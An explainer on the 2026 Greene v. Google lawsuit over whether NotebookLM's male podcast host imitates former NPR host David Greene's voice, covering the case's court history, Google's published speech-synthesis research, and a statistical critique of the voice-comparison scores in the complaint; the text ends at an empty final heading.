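# Greene v. Google: the lawsuit over the male podcast voice in NotebookLM

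## David Greene, NotebookLM and the course of the lawsuit

David Greene, a former host of the American public radio program *Morning Edition*, is suing Google over the male voice in NotebookLM, an artificial intelligence (AI) tool that can turn a user's documents into a podcast with two computer-generated hosts. He alleges that Google copied or imitated his voice. Google denies this and says the voice comes from an actor it hired. Greene filed the suit, *Greene v. Google*, in a California state court on January 23, 2026, against Google LLC and its parent company, Alphabet Inc. As of early December 2026, the case is back in that court after nearly five months in federal court, and no judge or jury has decided whether Google did what Greene alleges.

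### Greene's career and the email from a former colleague

Greene grew up in Pittsburgh. In 2005 he joined NPR (National Public Radio), which produces news programs for public stations across the United States. He covered the White House for four years and all of Hillary Clinton's 2008 presidential campaign, according to his *Complaint* (2026). The White House Correspondents' Association gave him its 2008 Merriman Smith Award for deadline coverage of the presidency. He then reported from Moscow and wrote *Midnight in Siberia*, a bestseller about a journey on the Trans-Siberian Railway.

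In 2012 Greene became a host of *Morning Edition*, NPR's morning news program. About 13 million listeners heard him there, by NPR's count, the Washington Post reported in a profile that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *He spent decades perfecting his voice*. He also hosted NPR's morning news podcast, *Up First*. In the complaint, Greene gives 2021 as the year he left *Morning Edition*, while the Post, citing NPR, gives 2020. NPR posted a notice titled "A New Chapter for David Greene" in October 2020, so the earlier date may simply refer to his last months on the air and the later one to his formal departure.

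Greene has kept working in audio since then. He co-founded the company Fearless Media and hosts *Left, Right & Center*, a weekly political program from the Southern California station KCRW, in which he takes the moderate position between guests from the left and the right. He also hosts *Sports in America with David Greene*, an interview show that 99 radio stations picked up within four months, and *David Greene is Obsessed*, a podcast with celebrity guests. In the suit, he argues that AI podcasts in a voice like his compete with these shows and make his voice harder to license.

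Don Gonyea, a longtime political correspondent, mentored Greene at NPR, where Greene learned to talk as if to a friend in the room instead of a mass audience. He spent years trying to cut down on his "uhhs" and "likes" but never quite got rid of them. Many people also noticed an informal delivery with a few stumbles in the NotebookLM hosts.

Greene had not heard of NotebookLM when a former co-worker emailed him in the fall of 2024 to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. "I'm probably the 148th person to ask this," the colleague wrote. Greene told the Post that he was "completely freaked out" when he listened to the tool, and that his wife's eyes popped when he played her the voice. More emails and texts followed from friends, relatives and co-workers. Greene's account in the complaint is slightly different. He says there that several prominent journalists and people who had tried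 a NotebookLM podcast on Spotify alerted him. Spotify released that podcast only in December 2024, so the colleague's email probably came first and the Spotify listeners wrote later. Greene then consulted a company that makes voice-recognition software and attached its scores to the complaint. He sued more than a year after the first email.

### NotebookLM and its two hosts

Google showed a prototype of the tool, then called Project Tailwind, at its developer conference in May 2023 and released it as NotebookLM that July. A user creates a "notebook" and adds sources, which can be PDFs, text files, web pages, links to YouTube videos, audio files or pasted text. According to the complaint, a notebook can hold up to fifty sources. NotebookLM then answers questions about them and summarizes them. The main difference from a general chatbot is that it works from what the user has supplied.

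In September 2024 Google added the feature at issue, Audio Overviews, which turns the sources in a notebook into what Google's *The inside story of building NotebookLM* calls a podcast-style conversation between two AI "hosts". A male and a female voice introduce the material, explain it to each other, draw connections and banter. Users can create the recording with one click and download it. A reviewer for the travel-technology publication WIT, whom Greene quotes, heard "the flow and cadence of your typical NPR explainer", including "uhms" and "aahs". In October 2024 Google began to let users give the hosts instructions before a recording, such as what to focus on.

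The suit concerns the default male voice, which Greene calls "Charlie" in the complaint. He is not entirely consistent about how much choice users have. In one paragraph he describes a menu of male and female voices, regional accents and ages, but the WIT reviewer he quotes heard the same two voices every time. His key allegation is that the voice he recognizes as his own was the default, and still was when he filed.

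Spotify brought the two hosts to people who had never opened NotebookLM. In December 2024, it added a short AI podcast to "Wrapped", its annual summary of what each subscriber listened to, in which the NotebookLM hosts discussed the listener's own results. The podcast was available to English-language users in seven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Greene cites figures showing that app engagement rose 40% after the 2024 campaign and that 10.5 million users shared their summaries, and he infers that Google used his voice to make itself and its partners more financially successful. The figures are weak support for this because they cover Wrapped as a whole, which was already popular (9 million users had shared summaries the year before), and do not separate people who played the podcast from people who posted a picture of their favorite songs.

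It is also hard to establish how many people hear the male host now. Google renamed the product Gemini Notebook in July 2026. In *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the product, put its audience at more than 30 million people and over 600,000 organizations (Woodward, 2026). The figure is first-hand, but it includes people who only type questions about their files. For Audio Overviews alone, Google has said that the number created each day doubled in two weeks after it added more than 80 languages in April 2025, but it did not give the starting number.

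Greene alleges in the complaint that hundreds of thousands of people, "if not millions", have made millions of podcasts with his voice, but he gives no source for either number. He cites an outside estimate of about 28 million visits to NotebookLM over three months around the start of 2025, but one person can visit many times without making a podcast. He also cites Alphabet's revenue of $90.23 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and Google's 270 million paid subscriptions. Google sold expanded access to NotebookLM as part of a $19.99 monthly bundle, so neither figure shows how much the podcasts earn. The number of podcasts could matter a good deal if Greene wins, because he asks for statutory damages for each one generated.

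### What Greene claims and how Google answers

Greene alleges that Google used recordings of his broadcasts to train the model behind the male host, without asking or paying him. He also alleges that, "regardless of the precise technical means used", Google deliberately made the host sound so much like him that ordinary listeners believed they were hearing him. The second allegation gives him a case even if his recordings never went into the model. He told the Post that he is not "some crazy anti-AI activist" and that Google should have asked his permission first. He was also troubled that strangers could use a voice like his to spread conspiracy theories.

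Google spokesperson José Castañeda told the Post that the allegations were "baseless" and that the male voice came from a professional actor whom Google had hired and paid. In court, Google first argued that Greene's claims amount to copyright claims and so belong under federal law.

Greene brings four claims, all under California law:

- violation of section 3344 of the California Civil Code, a statute on the knowing commercial use of another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness;
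- unfair competition, under section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code;
- violation of the common-law right of publicity, a right that California courts developed and that lets people control the commercial use of their identity;
- unjust enrichment, or "quasi-contract", a claim for the return of gains that a defendant has no fair basis to keep.

Greene is not suing for copyright infringement. Besides money, he wants the court to order Google to delete any data it acquired from him and to stop offering products that rely on it. He has asked for a jury trial.

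### From the complaint to the demurrer

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 23 | Greene files the complaint in Santa Clara County Superior Court |
| February 2 | Greene serves the complaint on Google and Alphabet |
| February 15 | The Washington Post reports the suit |
| March 2 | Google removes the case to federal court |
| April 29 | Greene asks the federal court to send the case back |
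| July 23 | The federal court remands the case to Santa Clara County |
| October 29 | Radio Ink reports that a state judge has overruled Google's demurrer |

Greene filed the suit in January, but many accounts date it to February, when the press found it. The Post's story ran on a Sunday, more than three weeks after the filing. TheWrap followed the next day, and on February 17 NPR aired a segment on its own former host, Fadel's *Former 'Morning Edition' host accuses Google of stealing his voice* (2026). The Post and TheWrap both noted that Greene had filed the month before, but the detail is easy to miss. Federal records list the case under March 2, the day it reached federal court, and under a different number (3:26-cv-01773, against 26CV485291 in the state court). Law360's *Greene v. Google LLC et al* (2026) lists the nature of the federal suit as "Copyright", which fits Google's theory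 of the dispute and not the claims Greene brought.

A civil lawsuit opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what he believes happened, which laws he thinks the defendant broke and what he wants the court to do. These are allegations, and they become findings only if a judge or jury accepts them after weighing evidence. The two are easy to confuse in this case because the judges have so far had to describe the dispute largely in Greene's terms. In the federal ruling, for example, the judge refers to "the fact that" the NotebookLM voice is "substantially similar" to Greene's. He had heard no evidence on the resemblance and was describing Greene's claim, citing a paragraph of the complaint.

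A defendant can remove a case, meaning transfer it from state court to federal court, if the federal court could have heard it in the first place. The defendant normally has 30 days to do this after being formally served with the complaint, and Google did it on the 28th day. In its *Notice of Removal of Civil Action* (2026), Google argued that federal copyright law displaces all four claims because they concern the copying and use of recordings of Greene's voice. It also filed a motion to dismiss, arguing that the claims would fail even if copyright law did not displace them.

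In his *Plaintiff's Notice of Motion and Motion to Remand* (2026), Greene asked the federal court to remand the case, or return it, to the state court in Santa Clara County where it began. He also asked Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to put Google's motion to dismiss on hold until he had decided which court should hear the case. Breyer refused in early May, the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in *Judge Breyer agrees with Google and denies stay of its motion* (2026). On July 23, he issued an *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), based on the written filings and without a hearing. He concluded that Greene's claims concern the use of his voice and fall outside copyright, and he did not rule on the motion to dismiss.

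Greene's lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner announced the result in *BSF Team Secures Early Victory for David Greene*. Greene won on which court should hear the case and on Google's copyright argument for moving it. The judge was not asked to decide whether the voice is Greene's, or close enough to his to break the law.

Back in state court, Google filed a demurrer, California's term for a motion arguing that a complaint states no valid claim even if every fact in it is true. If a judge sustains a demurrer, the case can end before anyone has produced evidence. The judge in Santa Clara County overruled Google's, which lets the case go on, according to *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026), an October 29 article in the radio trade publication Radio Ink. The ruling itself may be some days older. It requires Google to respond to the complaint, but it does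 not make Greene's account of the voice any more or less likely to be true, because a demurrer takes the plaintiff's facts as given. As of early December 2026, neither the court nor the parties appear to have announced a trial date.

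## How a synthetic podcast voice is made and how it could come to resemble Greene

Google has not published a full account of how it made the male host voice, but its researchers have described the technology behind it in several papers and a blog post. These show where a particular person's voice can enter such a system, and so which of Google's files could confirm or refute Greene's account.

### From documents to speech

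An Audio Overview starts as text. A language model, which learns to write from large amounts of text, reads the user's documents and writes a conversation for two speakers. Two Google employees discussed this step in October 2024 in *How NotebookLM Was Made*, an episode of Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. Usama Bin Shafqat, the engineer who worked on the audio, said the team combined Gemini 1.5, a Google language model, with audio models from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The team gave the speakers different views of the material because constant agreement is dull to hear.

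The script also affects how the hosts sound. Shafqat said that the audio model imitates breathing, pauses and laughter, and the script signals where they would make sense. Some of the "uhhs" and "likes" that Greene recognized may therefore have come from the text model that writes the script.

A second model turns the script into sound. Raw digital speech is hard for a model to predict because even modest quality takes 16,000 numbers per second. Google's researchers get around this with a neural codec, software that learns to compress audio into short codes and rebuild the audio from them. *AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) used a Google codec called SoundStream. It divides a recording into slices of 20 milliseconds, or 50 per second, and computes a list of numbers that describes each slice. It then replaces that list with the closest entry in a table of 1,024 learned patterns.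 A second table corrects part of the remaining error, a third corrects part of what is left, and so on through 12 tables. Each choice from a table is a "token", so one second of speech becomes 50 × 12 = 600 tokens. The tokens from the first few tables carry the speaker's identity and the recording conditions, and the later ones add fine detail.

Once speech is a string of tokens, a model can learn to predict it much as a language model predicts text. AudioLM first predicts "semantic" tokens, a separate and coarser set that mostly captures what the speaker is saying. It then predicts SoundStream's "acoustic" tokens, which mostly capture what the speaker sounds like. When Borsos and colleagues left out the semantic tokens, the model's output kept the speaker's voice but was often babble.

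AudioLM could continue a recording but could not read a script. *Speak, Read and Prompt* (Kharitonov, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) added that ability with one model that converts text into semantic tokens and another that converts semantic tokens into acoustic ones. *SoundStorm* (Borsos, Sharifi and colleagues, 2023) then made the acoustic step about a hundred times faster by predicting many tokens at once, and generated two-person conversations from transcripts that marked each change of speaker. If the transcript contained filler words, the synthetic speakers hesitated over them as people do.

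### How a short recording sets the voice

A speech model can say the same words in different voices. In the AudioLM paper, Borsos and colleagues tested this by taking the semantic tokens from real recordings and having AudioLM generate new acoustic tokens to go with them. The sentences stayed the same, but the voice usually changed. A classifier trained to distinguish 291 speakers identified the original one only 3.2% of the time. When the researchers also gave AudioLM the acoustic tokens from three seconds of the original speaker and had it continue the recording, the classifier identified the speaker 92.6% of the time, even though AudioLM had not been trained on any of these speakers. Human raters did no better than chance at telling the continuations from real speech.

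This works because a recording that begins in one voice normally continues in the same voice, and the model has learned that pattern from thousands of hours of speech. To train their system to do this, Kharitonov and colleagues took two separate stretches from each training recording, gave the model one as a sample of the voice, and had it learn to produce the other. The system could then speak any text in the voice of a new sample. In a test with three-second clips from 40 people who were not in the training data, a classifier matched the output to the right person 92.4% of the time. Without a clip, the system used a different random voice each time. A podcast with the same two hosts in every episode therefore needs a way to keep their voices the same.

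Developers can set a model's voice with a reference clip or by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of chosen recordings. After enough extra training on one actor's recordings, a model can produce that actor's voice by default. With both methods, the recordings that set the voice are separate from the much larger collection used to train the model to speak.

A synthetic voice can also take its sound from one person and its delivery from another. When Borsos and colleagues generated several voices from the same semantic tokens, the voices differed only slightly in rhythm and intonation. Greene alleges that the male host has his tone, cadence and mannerisms, but these need not all come from a single recording.

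### What Google has confirmed about NotebookLM

Google DeepMind described the speech model behind Audio Overviews in an October 30, 2024 post, *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation* (Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi, 2024). The model builds on earlier research: SoundStream, AudioLM and SoundStorm. It takes a script with speaker markers and produces two minutes of dialogue in under three seconds.

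They trained it in two rounds. The first used hundreds of thousands of hours of speech from sources the post does not identify. The second used a much smaller set of unscripted conversations between voice actors, with "umm"s and "aah"s, and taught the model to switch reliably between speakers and produce studio-quality sound.

Google published the post almost fifteen months before Greene sued, so it did not invent the voice actors in response to his complaint. The post is also consistent with Google's later denial. Oremus, in *He spent decades perfecting his voice. Now he says Google stole it*, quotes the company as saying that the sound of the male voice is "based on a paid professional actor Google hired". Neither account gives the actor's name or explains whether the male host is one of the actors in the fine-tuning conversations. They also don't explain whether Google set his voice with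 a reference clip, fine-tuning or another method.

In the complaint, *David L. Greene v. Google LLC, and Alphabet Inc* (2026), Greene states that NotebookLM's technology derives from AudioLM, and Google's post supports this. He then concludes that Google must have processed recordings of his voice for use in AudioLM. His reasons are his fame, the podcast voice's resemblance to his, and the ability of Google or its partners to capture radio, podcasts and audiobooks. The last reason shows only that Google could have used his recordings, not that it did. The AudioLM paper that Greene cites doesn't support his conclusion, because it describes a model trained on 60,000 hours of audiobook readings from a public research collection. But Google used several times as much speech for NotebookLM itself, and audiobooks may be only a small part of that.

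Greene also alleges that Google relied on AudioLM "to identify a voice" for its default host. AudioLM generates speech, and the AudioLM paper contains no method for choosing a host, so people probably made that choice. Raiza Martin, who led the NotebookLM team, told Latent Space that the team had a very good "character designer" and needed firm opinions about who the two hosts were. The team's notes and messages would be more useful to Greene than details of how AudioLM works.

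The 2024 description may no longer fit the product, because the technology site The Decoder reported in *Google expands "Audio Overviews" to 75 languages using Gemini-based audio production* that Google was moving the feature to audio produced entirely with Gemini. Greene alleges that the male host still had his voice in January 2026, after several updates. If the voice did survive a change of model, Google probably kept the set of recordings that defines it and used them again. Google's control over the voices is imperfect, however. It warns in its help page *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook* that people who talk with the hosts may hear random speaker switches or a "third voice".

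### Where the name "Charlie" comes from

ElevenLabs sells synthetic voices. Greene writes in the complaint that the company is "one of the creators behind NotebookLM" and refers to the male host as "Charlie", but the Latent Space interview he cites supports neither claim.

Charlie is Latent Space's own AI co-host. The episode's introduction calls him "our ElevenLabs-powered AI co-host Charlie" and reminds regular listeners that they may have heard him before, then turns to NotebookLM as a separate subject. The guests, Martin and Shafqat, both worked for Google and credited the audio models to DeepMind. Neither said ElevenLabs had any part in NotebookLM.

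In the interview, Martin and Shafqat said the team had decided not to name the hosts, which contradicts the idea that Google gave the male host this name. Steven Johnson, an author who worked on NotebookLM, had suggested leaving them unnamed. Martin was amused that users kept trying to find out the hosts' names.

Greene relies on this mistake later, when he accuses Google of creating "a fake character (under the alias 'Charlie')" to hide the imitation and of training a voice model that became known by that name. Without the alias, that part of his concealment allegation has no support. His main claims do not depend on the name, since a voice can imitate someone without having one. But the error is a reason to check the complaint's other technical statements against their sources.

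### Four possible origins of the resemblance

If the male host does sound a good deal like Greene, this could have happened in at least four ways, and each would leave different records at Google.

| How the resemblance arose | Records that would show it | Fits Google's paid-actor statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Google built the voice from Greene's recordings | Clips of Greene among the reference or fine-tuning files, and settings that link them to the default voice | No |
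| Greene's recordings were in the general training data, but another person's recordings set the voice | Lists of training files or download logs that include his shows, plus a separate set of actor recordings | Yes |
| Google chose or directed an actor to sound like Greene | Casting notices, audition notes, session tapes or messages that mention Greene or use his shows as a model | Yes |
| Google hired an actor who happens to sound like Greene | The actor's contract and raw recordings, and casting papers with no reference to Greene | Yes |

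Google's statement, if true, rules out only the direct use of Greene's recordings to build the voice. It does not cover why Google picked this actor, what instructions the actor received or what else the model learned from. Hiring an actor also does not settle the legal question, because federal courts applying California law have held companies liable for using hired sound-alikes.

The actor's unprocessed recordings would probably be the most informative evidence. If the actor sounds like Greene when speaking normally, the resemblance came from him, and the remaining dispute is why Google chose him. If he sounds like Greene only in the session tapes, someone may have directed him that way. If he never sounds like Greene but the male host does, something in Google's process changed the voice, and the reference files and training data would need much closer examination.

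Google had little technical need to build the voice from Greene's broadcasts. A few seconds of clean speech can be enough to set a voice, and Google already had studio recordings of professional actors. Greene's complaint suggests that his recordings were unusually good material because decades on air left clear samples of his speech at different speeds and in different moods. He also alleges that Google had a commercial motive, since a familiar voice would appeal to frequent podcast listeners. That would equally be a reason for Google to direct an actor to sound like him.

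It is harder to say whether general training data could push an actor's voice toward Greene's. A three-second clip leaves out much about a voice, such as how the speaker laughs or stresses a long sentence, and the model fills the gaps with patterns it learned elsewhere. If many of those patterns came from public radio, the host might pick up a public-radio manner. Greene's own share of the data would probably be small, since even 1,000 hours of his speech would make up at most half a percent of a collection of 200,000 hours or more. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, similarly suggested to Oremus that a jury might find the voice to be an "archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery" that the system had learned from a large dataset, in which case Greene might lose.

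It may also be hard to separate an accident from a deliberate imitation. A casting notice could ask for a warm, conversational public-radio host without naming anyone, and the actor or director could still have had Greene in mind. Greene argues that the resemblance cannot be a coincidence, given his long career in radio. His career makes it more likely that people at Google knew his voice, but it also means that millions of listeners could compare any similar voice to his. A resemblance to an unknown actor would have gone unnoticed.

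### What the resemblance and the hired actor can prove

Greene's main argument that Google trained on his recordings is that his voice, "including even mannerisms", could not be in the podcasts unless it had first been in the training data (paragraph 16 of the complaint). In paragraph 13, he makes the more general claim that a language model can output only the kinds of things it was trained on.

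Google's published experiments show that a system can reproduce a voice that was not in its training data. For the SoundStorm dialogues, Borsos and colleagues recorded short exchanges between volunteer voice actors whose speech was not in the training data, and the system continued the conversations in their voices. If one of those volunteers had sounded like Greene, the synthetic dialogue would have too, even if the model had never trained on his broadcasts. The same would be true if developers fine-tuned a model on an actor who sounds like him.

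The 92% results mean that the output was closer to the right speaker than to 290 others, which is easier than fooling someone's relatives. The speakers in those tests were reading audiobooks, so the results are little help in judging whether a model can pick up conversational habits from a short clip. For NotebookLM, though, Google also had the actors' unscripted conversations, and hesitations like Greene's could have come from those.

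A resemblance is still some evidence of copying, and that evidence is stronger when the match is closer and more specific to Greene. The software scores attached to the complaint could therefore help him, but they measure how similar two voices are, not how the similarity came about.

Google's answer that it hired an actor is also incomplete. It can explain the source of the male host's voice, but not of the rest of the speech in the training data. An actor who recorded for 2,000 hours a year would need a century to record 200,000 hours, so nearly all of the pretraining speech must have come from other people. Kharitonov and colleagues used audiobooks, but they listed podcasts and radio among the plentiful online sources of speech without transcripts. According to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026), book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta over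 the alleged use of their voices to develop AI, and both companies were asking federal judges in August to dismiss those suits.

Greene's shows could plausibly be in Google's collection, since he spent years on a national program and his podcasts are easy to download, but nobody outside Google has shown that they are. A list of the pretraining files could show whether they were included, and Greene's lawyers can seek one now that the state judge has let the case proceed.

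## What software scores and listeners show about the resemblance

Greene has two kinds of evidence that the male host sounds like him: scores from voice-comparison software, and the reactions of people who thought of him when they heard the podcasts. The scores, which come from an email he attached to the complaint as Exhibit 2, support his claim of a close resemblance. The company that produced them also concluded that Google had trained its model on his voice, which the scores cannot show.

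### How software scores a pair of voices

Speaker-recognition software first converts each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of usually a few hundred numbers that represents how the speaker sounds. Developers train the software on recordings of thousands of people to produce similar lists for the same person and different lists for different people, whatever they are talking about. WeSpeaker's developers trained their model on more than a million recordings of 5,994 speakers, according to *Wespeaker* (2022). WeSpeaker is one of the tools the company used.

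The software then compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top half is the sum of the products from multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other. The bottom half is the product of the two lists' lengths, with each list treated as an arrow whose length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing the top by the bottom gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they point in opposite directions.

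Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, with recording A at (3, 4) and recording B at (5, 0). The top half of the formula is 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15. Both arrows have length 5, so the bottom half is 5 × 5 = 25. The score is 15 / 25 = 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. A third recording at (4, 3) would score 24 / 25 = 0.96 against A, an angle of about 16 degrees.

### The scores in Exhibit 2

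The company ran four models on recordings of Greene and the male host voice. Greene writes that the company used episodes of *Left, Right & Center* and *Morning Edition*.

| Model | Greene against the male host voice |
|---|---|
| WeSpeaker ResNet-34 | 0.6101 |
| Name unreadable | 0.5575 |
| TitaNet-Large | 0.6000 |
| SpeechBrain | 0.5300 |

The public copy of the exhibit is a poor scan. The names of the company and the second model are both missing, so that model may be the company's own. The year in the email's date looks like 2021, three years before Audio Overviews existed. The date is most likely October 29, 2024, because one of the recordings is titled "Election 2024" and Greene first heard the voice that fall. In that case, the company tested the voice within two months of its release and before the Spotify podcast came out. Greene later made a second comparison with two 2025 episodes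 of *Left, Right & Center*, but he attached audio without new scores.

In the email, the company reports a "confidence of 53-60%" that Google used Greene's voice to train its model, on a scale from -100% to 100%. It considers the chance that two recordings come from the same person "relatively high" above a cut-off that looks like 30% in the scan, but Greene gives the cut-off as 50% in paragraph 59 of the complaint. The complaint may well be right, since a blurred 5 can look like a 3.

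The difference matters because of the company's results for other NPR hosts. It compared them with the male host to check that his voice was not simply close to NPR voices in general. It also compared two women with NotebookLM's female host.

| Comparison | Recordings and scores |
|---|---|
| Gene Demby and the male host | "Spitting on Andrew Jackson's Grave" 0.0807; "Two Palestinian Writers" 0.1369; "Haitian immigrants" about 0.09 |
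| A. Martinez and the male host | "Stanley Tucci Shares Insights" 0.3500; "Tias and Primas" 0.2785 |
| Adrian Ma, Darian Woods and the male host | "Election 2024" 0.1554; "Rebranding Private Army" 0.1496; "Pharmacy Benefit Managers" 0.1096; "Fed Cuts Interest Rates" 0.0627 |
| B.A. Parker, Ayesha Rascoe and the female host | "Party of One" 0.0776; "Ta-Nehisi Coates" 0.1110; transcripts 0.2125, -0.0402 and -0.0370 |
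| A. Martinez and Greene | "Stanley Tucci" 0.3400; "Tias and Primas" 0.2400 |

The lines of the email run together in the scan, so the table groups Ma with Woods and Parker with Rascoe, and "Haitian immigrants" is probably one of Demby's. Dashes are also hard to tell from minus signs. Most entries have one short line between the title and the number, but one has a dash and then a minus sign. The single lines are therefore probably dashes, which would make most of the scores small positive numbers. Martinez's scores are very likely positive, since his scores against Greene are about the same size and follow a colon.

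At a cut-off of 30%, one of Martinez's recordings counts as a match for both the male host and Greene. The match with Greene is false, because Martinez and Greene are different people. At a cut-off of 50%, neither of Martinez's recordings passes and all four of Greene's scores do, though SpeechBrain's passes by only 0.03.

Whichever cut-off is right, the male host scored higher against Greene than against any of the four other men. Greene's lowest score was 0.53, and the highest score for the other men was 0.35. This is the most useful result in the exhibit because it counts against the idea that the software would have matched the host to any man on public radio.

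### Why a score of 0.6 is not a 60% probability

The company's scale goes down to -100%, so its scores can't be probabilities. The company seems to have multiplied the cosines by 100 and called the result "confidence". A cosine of 0.6 means two embeddings are 53 degrees apart. To convert that into a probability, an analyst also needs to know how often pairs of recordings from the same person get such a score and how often pairs from different people do.

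Those rates vary between models. One model might give most same-person pairs a score above 0.7, while another gives them 0.5. There is no natural cut-off, so users choose one according to which mistake they want to avoid. A bank that identifies customers by voice might set it high to keep out impostors, but would then turn away more of its real customers. The company used one cut-off for all four models and gave no error rate for any of them. It identified one of the models only as SpeechBrain, a toolkit that can run more than one speaker-recognition model.

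Researchers usually summarize a model's accuracy as an "equal error rate". This is the error rate at the cut-off score where the share of different-speaker pairs that the model wrongly accepts equals the share of same-speaker pairs that it wrongly rejects. *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures* (2023) points out that this rate does not describe how the scores are spread. The paper therefore also compares cosine scores for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, using 46,000 random pairs of recordings. Exhibit 2 has no such comparison.

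The WeSpeaker ResNet-34 model, which gave Greene his highest score, has published error rates. Its developers tested it on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrities' speech from online videos.

| Test set | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1, original | 0.723% |
| VoxCeleb1, Extended | 0.867% |
| VoxCeleb1, Hard | 1.532% |
| VoxSRC 2023, validation | 3.660% |

The original test has only 40 speakers, and *Speaker embeddings by modeling channel-wise correlations* (2021) describes the Extended and Hard sets as much larger and more representative. The Hard set compares people only with others of the same gender and nationality, which roughly doubles the error rate. The last figure comes from *Wespeaker baselines for VoxSRC2023* (2023), which covers a speaker-recognition competition where the same type of model had about five times the error rate it had on the original test. A low error rate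 in one test may therefore be weak evidence of accuracy in comparing two similar-sounding American men.

Even the right error rate would not apply directly to Greene's 0.6101, because the WeSpeaker developers adjusted their scores with a method called AS-Norm before counting errors. AS-Norm also scores each recording against a set of other speakers and rescales the original score relative to those results. A score of 0.5 is stronger evidence of a match if the recording scores close to zero against other speakers than if it scores 0.4 against nearly everyone. The company does not mention an adjustment and seems to have reported plain cosine scores.

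The male host is also synthetic. The Washington Post noted, in the profile reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that people more commonly use this kind of software to find or rule out a match between real humans. Because copying is imperfect, a synthetic copy could score lower against its original than two real recordings of the same person would, which would make 0.6 stronger evidence of a match than it looks. But a speech model could also smooth out some of the small differences between men's voices, which would make 0.6 weaker evidence. Testing this would require copying the voices of known people with a similar system and scoring the copies against the originals and against other people.

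None of this concerns what Google trained on. In the published tests, researchers knew whether the same person had made both recordings, so they could count the model's mistakes. To support the company's conclusion, researchers would need to build speech models with and without a certain person's recordings, then check whether they could tell from the scores which models had been trained on them. The company doesn't mention such a test. Its chief executive cites only "our experience with these voice recognition models" for the "confident opinion" that Google trained on Greene's voice.

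### How many other men would match

Even an accurate test produces many false matches when it compares enough people. Suppose software wrongly matches 1% of unrelated men to the male host. In a pool of 10,000 unrelated men, it would match 100. If the pool also contained the one man whose recordings Google used, and the software was certain to match him, he would be one of 101 matches. With no other evidence, each matched man would have about a 1% chance of being the source.

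The result depends heavily on the false-match rate. The same pool would produce about 72 false matches at WeSpeaker's lowest equal error rate in the table above, and about 366 at its highest. Even in a pool of 100 men, a 1% rate gives a 63% chance of at least one false match. The company's control group of four men is far too small to measure such a rate. Even if the true rate were 10%, there would be a 66% chance that none of the four matched.

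Several people who knew Greene's voice had picked him out before the company ran its software, so his odds are better than the one in 101 that would apply if he had been found by searching 10,000 voices. But this also means that the software tested a man who already sounded similar to the podcast voice. Such men will tend to score higher than men chosen at random, whether or not Google used their recordings. The scores and the emails from friends therefore partly measure the same resemblance, and a court should not treat them as fully independent evidence.

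### What a forensic expert would calculate

Forensic scientists deal with these problems by calculating a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one explanation predicts the evidence than another:

likelihood ratio = probability of the score if the first explanation is true / probability of the score if the second is true

For example, the first explanation might be that Google built the male host's voice from Greene's recordings, and the second that it used another man's. A ratio of 1 means the score does not help to choose between them. A ratio of 20 means the score is 20 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. This does not make the first explanation 20 times as likely to be true, because that also depends on the other evidence.

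Here is an example with invented numbers. An analyst copies 100 known voices with a system like Google's, and 40 of the copies score about 0.6 against the original speaker. The analyst then compares the copies with unrelated men, and 2 pairs in 100 score about 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.02 = 20. The analyst multiplies this ratio by the odds from all the other evidence. Even odds would become 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%, while odds of 1 to 100 would become 1 to 5, or about 17%.

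The choice of comparison group can change the answer a lot. If the analyst compares the copies only with men who present conversational radio shows, and 10 pairs in 100 reach 0.6, the ratio falls from 20 to 4, and a starting probability of 50% rises to 80% instead of 95%. Greene's lawyers would probably prefer the broad group and Google's the narrow one. The narrow group seems more realistic, because Google wanted a friendly podcast host and is unlikely to have picked its actor at random from all American men.

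The four models' results also can't be treated as independent evidence. Multiplying a ratio of 20 from each model to get 160,000 would be valid only if their errors were unrelated. The models analyzed the same voices and may have learned from overlapping collections of speech, so a microphone quirk or a common feature of radio voices that skews one model's result may well skew the others. Their agreement mainly shows that the result does not depend on one company's software.

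A likelihood ratio also compares only two explanations. If Google had directed an actor to sound like Greene and the actor did it well, the score might be about as high as if Google had used Greene's own recordings, and the ratio between those two explanations would be close to 1. Of the four possible origins of the voice, the software scores are most useful as evidence against a hired actor whose resemblance to Greene is weak or imaginary.

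### The comparisons that are missing

The company's control group is small and does not closely match Greene. The female hosts are not useful comparisons for a male voice, which leaves four men and about nine recordings. The company does not report the men's pitch, age or accent, or explain why it chose them. If they have higher voices than Greene or different accents, low scores for them are unsurprising. A better group would contain dozens of men of about Greene's age and pitch who host similar shows.

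Martinez, who became a host of *Morning Edition* in 2021, after Greene left, has by far the highest scores of the four. His voice may simply be more like Greene's, but the program's studio sound and manner of speaking could also have contributed. The scores for his two recordings differ by 0.07 against the male host and by 0.10 against Greene, so a change of episode alone can move a score by that much. For Greene, the company gives one number per model, and it is unclear from the email whether this is an average or the best result from several recordings.

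The company also did not say which model produced the control scores. Greene has four scores, but each control recording has only one. Different models score on different scales, so 0.35 and 0.53 can be compared directly only if both come from the same model.

The most useful missing comparison is between the male host and the actor Google says it hired. If the actor's normal speaking voice scored 0.85 against the host, well above Greene's 0.6, that would support Google's account, while a score of 0.3 would undermine it. An analyst should also compare the actor directly with Greene, and compare two of Greene's own recordings to find out how high two samples of the same voice score. Greene's lawyers could not have tested the actor in 2024, because Google had not named him, but they can ask for his recordings now.

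### Whom listeners heard

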